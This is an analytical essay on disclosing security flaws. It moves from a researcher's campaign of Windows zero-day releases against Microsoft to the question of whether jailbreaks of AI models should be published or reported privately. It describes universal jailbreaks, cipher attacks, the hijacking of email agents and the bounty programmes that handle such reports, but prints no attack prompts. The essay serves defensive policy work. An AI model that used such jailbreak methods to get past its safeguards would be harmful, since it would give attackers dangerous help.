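The researcher accused Microsoft of deleting the account they had used to report flaws, withholding payments for reports and removing their name from an advisory. They wrote that they could have sold the flaws for a lot of money. They also promised that another release on 14 July, the day of Microsoft's monthly security updates, would "make sure your bones are shattered".

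No outsider has verified these accusations, but other researchers had complained about Microsoft before. According to The Record, in 2024 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, criticised Microsoft for not acknowledging it when patching a flaw it had reported. In 2023 the head of the security company Tenable accused Microsoft of keeping customers in the dark about a flaw in its cloud service that went unpatched for months. These complaints make it more believable that Microsoft treated this researcher badly, but they don't show that it did.

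In its 27 May response, Microsoft called publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". It did not threaten the researcher by name. It had also disabled the researcher's accounts on GitHub and on its own reporting site, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*.

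Many security professionals took the sentence about the Digital Crimes Unit as a legal threat. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws, told TechCrunch that the mention of prosecution was over the top, The Next Web reported. She also objected to Microsoft using the word "responsible" again after dropping it in 2010, because she thought vendors used it only to call someone irresponsible. She thought that publishing a zero-day was not ideal, but that it was far worse for researchers to tell nobody, and that threats from vendors pushed them to stay silent.

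Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security engineer, said he was deeply uncomfortable with the company using its law enforcement contacts against people who post zero-days. According to Notebookcheck, he also pointed out that Microsoft had once hired a researcher known as SandboxEscaper after she published exploit code without warning. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said both sides might have been unreasonable but thought the world's largest software vendor had to act maturely.

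Microsoft softened its May statement considerably on 1 June. It said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, but would work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and caused real harm through malicious activity. Microsoft still gets to judge when a publication stops being research and becomes malicious. Nightmare Eclipse suggested in reply that the company had already taken legal action.

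Microsoft's June updates fixed RedSun, one of the April flaws, and all three flaws released in May, according to Sophos (2026). Microsoft therefore patched the May flaws less than six weeks after they were published. Sophos also reports that attackers had already exploited one of them, YellowKey, which would bring the number of exploited flaws to four.

One of the May releases, MiniPlasma, showed that an earlier Microsoft patch was incomplete. James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero had privately reported the underlying flaw, and Microsoft had patched it in December 2020, so users had been relying on the incomplete repair for more than five years. This is the best argument that the campaign did some good, although a private report might have achieved the same thing.

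Hours after the June updates, which contained a record 200 fixes, the researcher released a seventh flaw, RoguePlanet (Constantin, 2026, *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*). Publishing on that day gives users the longest possible wait for the next regular update. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure helps attackers most in busy periods like this one.

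### What happened on 14 July and afterwards

The release was milder than the researcher had threatened. On 14 July the researcher published a single Windows flaw, LegacyHive, with the code deliberately weakened so that attackers could not use it immediately, according to SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops 'LegacyHive' Windows Zero-Day* (2026). The researcher said restoring the full version would take some work. Microsoft said it was investigating and repeated its support for coordinated disclosure.

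The researcher may have held back because of the criticism or Microsoft's softer statement, or may never have had anything worse to release. The weakened code shows that the researcher could have embarrassed Microsoft from the start while giving attackers less help.

According to the French site Developpez in *Après que Microsoft a menacé d'intenter une action en justice* (2026), Microsoft patched RoguePlanet on 30 June, about three weeks after publication. The researcher said the patch was inadequate and in August released ShieldBreak, another exploit for the same underlying flaw. Microsoft patched ShieldBreak as well, but on 8 September the researcher published ShieldCrash, which got around that patch.

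Two patches that failed in one summer look like the poorly tested fixes that worried Spafford in 1994, but the flaw may just have been hard to fix, or Microsoft's repairs may often be incomplete. MiniPlasma supports the last explanation, because Microsoft wrote the failed 2020 patch after a private report.

In early September the researcher also published exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). The researcher's published grievances were all against Microsoft, so it is hard to see what putting the other companies' customers at risk was meant to achieve.

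A week later the researcher gave his name as Abdelhamid Naceri. He said he had worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center in Germany until September 2024, when the company told him it was dismissing him. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) recounts Naceri's version of the dispute. He said Microsoft accused him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders but never told him which flaw, with whom or when. He turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued in a Cologne labour court, lost almost completely and spent more than $200,000. Microsoft had not publicly responded to this account when Burnel wrote.

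Naceri said the releases were a protest against his dismissal and "never about the bounties", although he had complained about unpaid bounties in the spring. He said he had asked only to be allowed to stay in Germany.

If that is right, the case is a poor test of whether coercive disclosure gets flaws fixed. Microsoft could not have stopped the releases by repairing its products, because he did not want repairs. Microsoft also says it had not delayed fixing the six flaws, because it did not know about them. Retaliation explains the campaign, including its timing and its spread to other vendors, better than an attempt to force repairs does. The users whose computers attackers broke into in April were harmed as a result of an employment dispute.

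The campaign is continuing. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, reported another release on 22 September. On 10 November Naceri published SignDrop, which gives an ordinary user complete control of some Windows 11 machines. According to TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026), independent analyst Will Dormann got it to work on only one of his computers. Microsoft said that Defender already blocked the attack and that the company had not seen anyone use it. The next regular updates were due four weeks later, on 8 December.

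### Where the costs fall

When someone publishes an exploit, the vendor loses some reputation and a lot of staff time. Its customers face the attacks, and they can often do little to protect themselves until there is a patch. Neither the organisations in the Kenna and Cyentia study nor the people running Defender in April 2026 chose when the exploit code came out.

Secrecy also harms customers. Attacks on secret flaws increase over time, and users who don't know about a flaw can't switch products or use a workaround. Anyone counting the victims of publication should also count the people attackers would have harmed if the flaw had stayed secret. That number is usually unknown, so each side can easily assume the figure it prefers.

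Research reasonably supports the claim that vendors respond faster when something about a flaw is published. The evidence that full disclosure makes attacks happen earlier and spread more widely is stronger than the evidence that it increases their total number. Nobody has measured how much faster vendors respond to working exploit code than to a credible announcement that a flaw exists. A person who publishes the code to force a fix is relying on that difference being large. If it is small, users risk earlier and more widespread attacks for little gain in response time.

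## Are flaws in AI models more like software bugs or like weapons information?

A jailbreak is like a software bug in that the developer can usually fix it, and like weapons information in that nobody can take back what the model has already produced. That hardly matters if the output is a rude poem, but someone who has obtained real help with a chemical weapon can still use it years after the developer has fixed the model.

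People who argue for publishing software flaws assume that pressure will produce a patch and that the patch will remove most of the danger. When either assumption is wrong, publishing a flaw can force a company to act without making the people at risk any safer.

### When disclosure helps security

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asked how much a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosing flaws in open-source software tends to help defenders more, because the flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn about them can repair the code. By contrast, an army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and learns almost nothing from outsiders in return. Some information helps both sides a lot, which favours sharing it with chosen recipients, and some helps neither much because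 it is already widely known.

How much secrecy helps depends largely on how often attackers can try. They can easily probe software thousands of times and share what they learn, so secrecy doesn't protect it for long. The same is true of a chatbot's safeguards, which anyone with an account can test repeatedly until the developer notices. A recipe for a weapon is different because an attacker needs to get it only once.

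Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing the conclusions of computer security. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generates text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them also made the comparison with computer security, objecting that embargoes on software flaws often lasted only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

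According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, somebody then works on it, and a solution exists that can reach everyone who needs it.

Software flaws are good candidates for publication by these criteria. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. AI misuse often has no such remedy because it exploits ordinary habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a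 significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

However, they were writing about new models and methods, not faults in a company's product. By their criteria, a jailbreak of a hosted model (one that runs only on computers its developer controls) is fairly close to a software flaw, because the developer can apply a fix for every user at once. They also considered whether defenders know about a problem and could solve it, but not whether defenders want to. Coercive disclosure is meant for defenders who could act but haven't, so it can have a benefit that their framework leaves out, provided there is something useful for the defender to do.

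### Can the developer fix it?

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Both could be right, because blocking a known class of jailbreaks is much easier than building a model that cannot be jailbroken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns when to refuse from examples, and that no model generalises perfectly from them. MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, also holds that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less harmful but cannot prevent them completely.

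The advantage has moved back and forth between attackers and defenders. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreaks of its latest defences. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The results come from different companies' models, so they don't show how much of the change was due to the new method.

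NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described a more modest goal when it announced a paper by Apostol Vassilev. A developer can't patch a language model once and expect it to stay safe, but it can keep searching for weaknesses until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

Some developers are much closer to that goal than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the safety organisation that Gleave leads, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of several models with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and others did not. If one company can make its model a hundred times more expensive to break than another's, the company with the weaker model can't reasonably say that nothing can be done. Google's argument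 is a poor reason to refuse reports, even though it is a good reason not to expect a permanent cure.

Fixing a flaw in an AI model has drawbacks that most software patches don't. CSET's *Securing AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. CNAS adds that defending against the strongest attacks often makes models refuse harmless requests too, a side effect Anthropic knowingly accepted with Fable 5. Someone who finds a flaw and forces the developer to respond within days may therefore get a crude fix that inconveniences the model's other users.

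Since 2020, software has also become less like the easy case that Shevlane and Dafoe described. Open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and patches can help attackers before they protect anyone. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Hurried patches may also break things. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, mention a week of outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others, which may have come from the rush to patch.

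Some of the software industry has responded with more secrecy. Saini, in *AI Openness*, describes companies that pool AI-discovered flaws privately and give repaired software to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public learns of the flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast has therefore narrowed, but largely because software flaws have become more dangerous to disclose, which gives no new reason to publish flaws in AI models.

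### Does it affect other developers, and can they recall the copies?

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. A flaw in one model can also spread to the products built on it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* warns that one flaw could recur in dozens of products and services.

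When the same jailbreak works on several developers' models, each developer has to change its own safeguards, whereas the maintainers of a popular code library can write one patch for a bug that affects thousands of programs. Someone who publishes a jailbreak to pressure one unresponsive developer may expose the models of several others who never received a report. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default, so a careful finder has to contact every affected developer separately.

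Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, were thinking about how to coordinate responses to such flaws before chatbots became popular. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) imagined giving machine-learning flaws CVE-IDs, the public identification numbers that software bugs receive. For a bug in one program, the number helps users identify which version to replace. But a flaw in a widely used training method may have no single vendor and no safe version to move to. CERT/CC had already published a notice about such a flaw in 2020, a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The institute later helped build FLARE-AI, which lets a finder send one report to several developers and agencies.

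The software analogy fits open-weight models much less well. Old software also stays in use for years, but most of its users would install a patch if they knew they needed it. A person who wants a downloaded model to help with an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model can therefore influence only later releases.

Publishing a flaw may also do less harm when the model can be downloaded, because skilled people can often remove its safeguards anyway. A recipe for bypassing them would mostly help people without that skill. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to influence the next release can leave out the recipe and report how often the model gave dangerous answers.

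### Can the people at risk protect themselves?

In 1994 der Mouse wanted the details of software flaws to protect machines that no vendor would repair. This is one of the best arguments for full disclosure, but it mostly fails for dangerous information from AI models, because the people an attacker might poison do not run the model and have nothing to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, observing that plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

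A case from 2003 is harder to judge. A computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices, hotels and apartment buildings. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing weaknesses was customary in his own field. Replacing the locks was expensive, but owners could at least decide whether the convenience of master keys was worth the risk, whereas potential victims of a chemical attack have no comparable choice.

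Some people at risk from AI flaws can protect themselves if they are warned. A bank can strengthen its network if it learns that a popular model has begun helping hackers, and a parent can stop a child from using a chatbot that gives advice on self-harm. The parent only needs to know that the chatbot gives such advice and how readily. The bank may also want to know what kinds of attack to expect, but that is much less detail than the full text of a jailbreak. A warning provides most of the protection in both cases, so protecting the public is a weak reason to publish the jailbreak as well.

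### Would attackers have found it anyway?

People who publish flaws often argue that attackers already knew about them. This is increasingly believable for software, because AI tools now help different people find the same flaws.

Attackers are looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also say that one of them helped find many universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public. A determined attacker could presumably do the same.

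How much a published jailbreak helps attackers therefore depends on how hard the model is to break. A new jailbreak for a poorly defended model saves them little effort, but one for a model with the best defenses may be something they lacked the resources to find. Publishing is likely to do the most damage when the developer has invested heavily in safeguards, and the least when the developer has neglected them and most needs the pressure. Even then, publication can help people with no skill, as the release of Firesheep did in 2010.

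Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government with its own AI researchers may learn nothing from a publication, but many other attackers have less talent and money. They also reject the excuse that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what they would want everyone in the field to do, because otherwise every researcher could use that excuse.

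That rule is sensible for researchers who might publish the same discovery. It applies less well when criminals are already using a jailbreak, because staying quiet no longer keeps it from them. Evidence of real attacks is a good reason to warn people quickly, though the warning does not have to include the jailbreak.

### Two disputes where no patch existed

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that official secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. They wanted to show that a journalist could work out the supposed secret from public sources and interviews.

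The US government sued to stop the magazine from publishing the article, in *United States v. Progressive*. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act protected weapons information wherever it came from, and that the article would help other countries build the bomb. The magazine cited the constitutional right to a free press and argued that something a freelance writer could piece together was not much of a secret.

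Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. Such a country is in the Goldilocks zone, with the resources to use the information but perhaps not to discover it quickly. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

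The magazine appealed, but no higher court decided whether the judge was right. On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published much of the same information in a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who researched nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb. The magazine embarrassed the government, but the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, which it wanted changed, are still in force.

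Warren's remark about technical details applies well to a jailbreak that yields weapons advice. Customers and legislators can discuss whether a company's safeguards failed without reading the advice. The remark is less convincing when the company denies the failure, because the details are then the proof. Even so, the finder could show them to a regulator or an independent expert.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was about whether scientists could publish a discovery while withholding its dangerous parts. By 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had created forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The arguments over who could use the details were much the same as for AI, although nobody was trying to coerce a company or regulator.

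In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It feared that somebody might use those details to cause a pandemic. Supporters of full publication answered that health agencies needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and that the work could help prepare vaccines.

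Flu researchers paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In February, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

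Redacting flu research proved unworkable in 2012 because laboratories in many countries watch for dangerous flu viruses, and any of them might have needed the withheld details. Sharing a jailbreak with those who need it is much easier, because only a handful of developers do, and the finder can send it to them privately if they will accept it. The flu researchers therefore had a better reason to publish dangerous details than someone who finds a jailbreak usually does.

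### Which kinds of flaw are closest to weapons information?

Offensive text is the AI flaw most like an ordinary software bug, and it is often less dangerous than one. The developer of a hosted model can reduce it, users can stop using the product, and an insulting answer gives an attacker almost no help. It may not count as a security vulnerability. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that the conventional definition requires harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Publishing examples is usually safe, and publishing more of them makes the claim easier to check, because one screenshot is weak evidence of how often the model behaves that way. Text that targets a real person is an exception, because publishing it repeats the harm.

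Self-harm advice is also more like a bug, though publishing it requires more care. The person at risk is often the user, and there may be no attacker. Families and schools can act on a warning, and the developer can change how the model responds. But a patch doesn't help someone who has already followed the advice, and published examples could reach the people they might hurt. Someone who finds the flaw can pressure the company by publishing how often the model failed and sending the conversations privately to the developer.

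Cyber misuse falls between software bugs and weapons information, and how close it is to either depends on what the model can do. If a jailbroken model only explains well-known attacks, the jailbreak is much like a software bug. If the model can find new software flaws and write working exploits for them, publishing the jailbreak could put millions of computers at risk. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair those flaws, and an exploit loses most of its value once people have installed the patch. But defenders may need months to repair the flaws and get the patches installed, while an attacker can start using the jailbreak the day it is published.

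CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain it. A cyber jailbreak that scores high on all four should be handled more like weapons information, at least until the developer fixes it.

The AI flaws most like weapons information are those that let users get help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer can block the jailbreak but cannot withdraw instructions that someone has saved, and potential victims can do little to protect themselves even if they know about the instructions. Some of what a model says about these subjects is in textbooks and gives an attacker little extra help, but a finder without expert training often can't tell which parts those are, and it would be reckless to publish the answers to find out.

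Anthropic already treats the two most dangerous kinds of flaw differently. It accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without an NDA and lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing, but it accepts chemical and biological reports only through a closed programme with an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks. They may be right about the company's motives, but there is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret longer for chemical and biological flaws, because almost nobody outside the AI companies could use them for defence. This doesn't justify barring finders indefinitely from saying that a jailbreak existed, since an attacker can do very little with the news that a developer has closed one.

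## What happens to reports of AI flaws made in private, and does going public do better?

Developers often fix ordinary security flaws in AI products after a private report, but people who privately report jailbreaks often get no useful reply. Publicity can bring a quicker reaction. But in two well-known cases, the company filtered some requests and left much of the problem in place. In both cases, it was also under other pressure.

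### Where can someone report a jailbreak?

In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test one through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws.

Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that accept security flaws. Google relies instead on buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had nowhere to explain the method that produced it. On a separate form for unlawful content, Google warns that it may take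 no action.

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep jailbreaks out of their main public bounties. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety flaws such as attackers hijacking its AI agents, and said it would handle jailbreaks through occasional private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its campaign on biological weapons permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign an NDA.

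Anthropic's closed programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks works in much the same way. After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. This channel pays nothing but lets finders report the same jailbreak to other developers.

People outside the bounties can report jailbreaks to Anthropic, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that such people have nowhere safe to report a chemical or biological jailbreak. Anthropic lists an email address for jailbreak reports from anyone in its May 2026 bounty policy and a different one in its Transparency Hub. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people come across on social media, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

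Many other AI vendors give finders no guidance on AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, found 115 vendors that had not updated theirs to cover AI flaws, including Samsung, Intel and Zoom. Some of these companies may still act on a report. The coding tool Cursor has patched AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, but a finder couldn't tell from the policy that it would.

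### Why do the bounties require silence?

Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants therefore can't reveal that a jailbreak existed or how it worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the restriction never expires, and they think it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

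The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Attackers could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful one openly is unsafe. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 programme were also attacking unreleased safeguards. Anthropic made the programme invite-only to give participants timely feedback, which would be harder with thousands of people sending reports. It has also argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

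Critics object mainly to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. Katie Moussouris, who criticised Microsoft's response to Nightmare Eclipse, asks why anyone would sign one for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. One user who was interested in the subject said an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments identify a real drawback, but a few forum posts are weak evidence that the NDA keeps skilled testers away.

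The NDAs also remove the threat of publication, and that threat was the reason Schneier came to accept giving vendors time. A finder who signs a permanent NDA gives up the threat before knowing whether the company will fix the flaw.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The developer usually decides what happens to a private report, often by criteria that the finder can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and knows many of the people involved. But he and Barton-Cooper say developers still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

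Outsiders have little information to check such complaints with. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, found that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six reports and had recently paid an average of $250, its minimum. The author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. OpenAI might also have been rejecting good reports to save money, but outsiders could not tell because it did not publish what it had rejected or why.

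Anthropic has gone some way towards a public standard. In a 2026 draft developed with industry partners, Anthropic proposes scoring cyber jailbreaks on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer can raise the level but can't lower it, which makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad score. However, a company that assesses its own jailbreaks still chooses the four scores.

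The last score gives the maximum to a jailbreak that is already public, but can give zero to one that a trusted finder keeps confidential. This makes sense as a measure of danger, because attackers can use the public one immediately. But if a developer handles reports in order of severity, a finder who posts a jailbreak online may get it fixed sooner than one who reports the same jailbreak privately. Developers could weaken this incentive to publish by promising to fix confidentially reported flaws by a set date.

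Publication seems to affect priorities elsewhere too. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw, or is about to, to decide what to handle first. Only two of the twelve reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, collected that information.

### What did the FLARE-AI survey find?

The twelve reporting systems in the survey belong to AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Nine allowed some form of public disclosure, but these included security programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that exclude jailbreaks, so the survey does not show that nine organisations would let someone publish a jailbreak they had found.

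Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more did not know about CERT/CC. Those who found the right forms often had to enter much the same information in several of them, because recipients rarely pass reports on. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

A few flaws also put the finder at legal risk. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime. Few of the systems gave guidance about this.

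Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Other reports need only six answers, though the finder can fill in up to 30 fields. The finder can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so the finder controls who sees the report.

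This should save finders a lot of work, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it gets more flaws reported or fixed. Developers can also still ignore the reports they receive. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a coordination centre with more authority, which would set the waiting period before publication and handle developers' requests for more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body to also grade the severity of flaws, pay finders with money from the developers, and publish how long each developer takes to fix its models.

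### Can a finder get into trouble for reporting a flaw?

Testing whether a model will give dangerous help usually breaks its developer's terms of use, so the developer could in principle respond to a report by suing the researcher or closing their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked developers for a safe harbour from both. Their most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were.

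Anthropic's policy still had this problem in May 2026. The company promised not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, but whether they had was left to its "sole determination". The policy also put jailbreaks out of scope, so researchers who tested the model's safeguards couldn't be sure that the promise covered them.

The terms are particularly awkward for anyone who wants to set a deadline. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no time limit for giving it. Reports must be unconditional and free of threats. The research guidelines forbid threatening to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner", so an ordinary 90-day deadline may well be acceptable, but Anthropic would decide whether it is.

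Anthropic sets deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software, so it would be fair for the company to say plainly that researchers can set it a similar deadline without losing their legal protection.

New laws may do little to protect researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none contained a safe harbour for security research done with AI tools. The bills would not forbid such research, because they regulate developers.

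### What have private reports achieved?

Private reporting can work, as it did with some companies in the case of Whisper Leak. This flaw could let someone monitoring a user's encrypted traffic guess what the user was discussing with a chatbot. The researchers who found it began telling 28 AI providers in June 2025, according to *Whisper Leak* (2025). xAI and OpenAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November, after giving the willing companies time to act.

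xAI responded very differently that October, when it sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. He had reported a universal jailbreak to the address that the company gives for problems with its models, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One showed redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon.

The type of flaw may explain much of the difference. Whisper Leak resembled a conventional security flaw, with a specific fix that a security team could install. Microsoft's Security Response Center also helped the researchers notify the companies, and a message from Microsoft is harder to overlook than one from an individual.

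Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also encourage silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the documents could later help prove negligence. The same fear might discourage a company from investigating a report thoroughly. But ignoring the email seems a poor defence, because the finder can still show that the company received it. There is no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits was why xAI did not answer Barton-Cooper.

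Barton-Cooper waited about ten months before he and Gleave described the episode in public. They disclosed that the jailbreak had existed and roughly what it produced, but withheld the prompts and the dangerous answers. In their essay, they mention no fix and no further reply from xAI. An attacker would learn very little from the essay, but a customer or regulator would learn something useful about how xAI handled reports.

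Even developers with reporting channels can be hard to reach. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers who had found jailbreaks in several companies' models say they wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They say they were told that the right teams would see their detailed report, but that they received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI thanked them and passed on their findings. They reported to Google twice through the reporting function in its Gemini chatbot, adding screenshots. They published the paper in September.

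Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May had listed another address for jailbreaks. The researchers apparently missed it, which supports the complaint by Longpre and colleagues that even experienced people struggle to find the right channel. Anthropic could easily fix this by using one address.

Even vendors that reply to a private report don't always fix the flaw. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) found flaws that could let attackers take control of AI agents that read and write email. Of the 67 vendors contacted, 22 acknowledged the problem. Sixteen of the flaws received CVE-IDs, but vendors hadn't fixed them by the time the paper was published. The paper left out the CVE-IDs so that attackers couldn't easily tell which products to target.

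These examples are too few and too varied to estimate how often private reports succeed. Researchers usually record their dealings with vendors only when they publish a paper, so the many reports that never led to a paper are missing. The cases suggest that private reports are more likely to succeed for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks.

### Did going public work for Grok 4?

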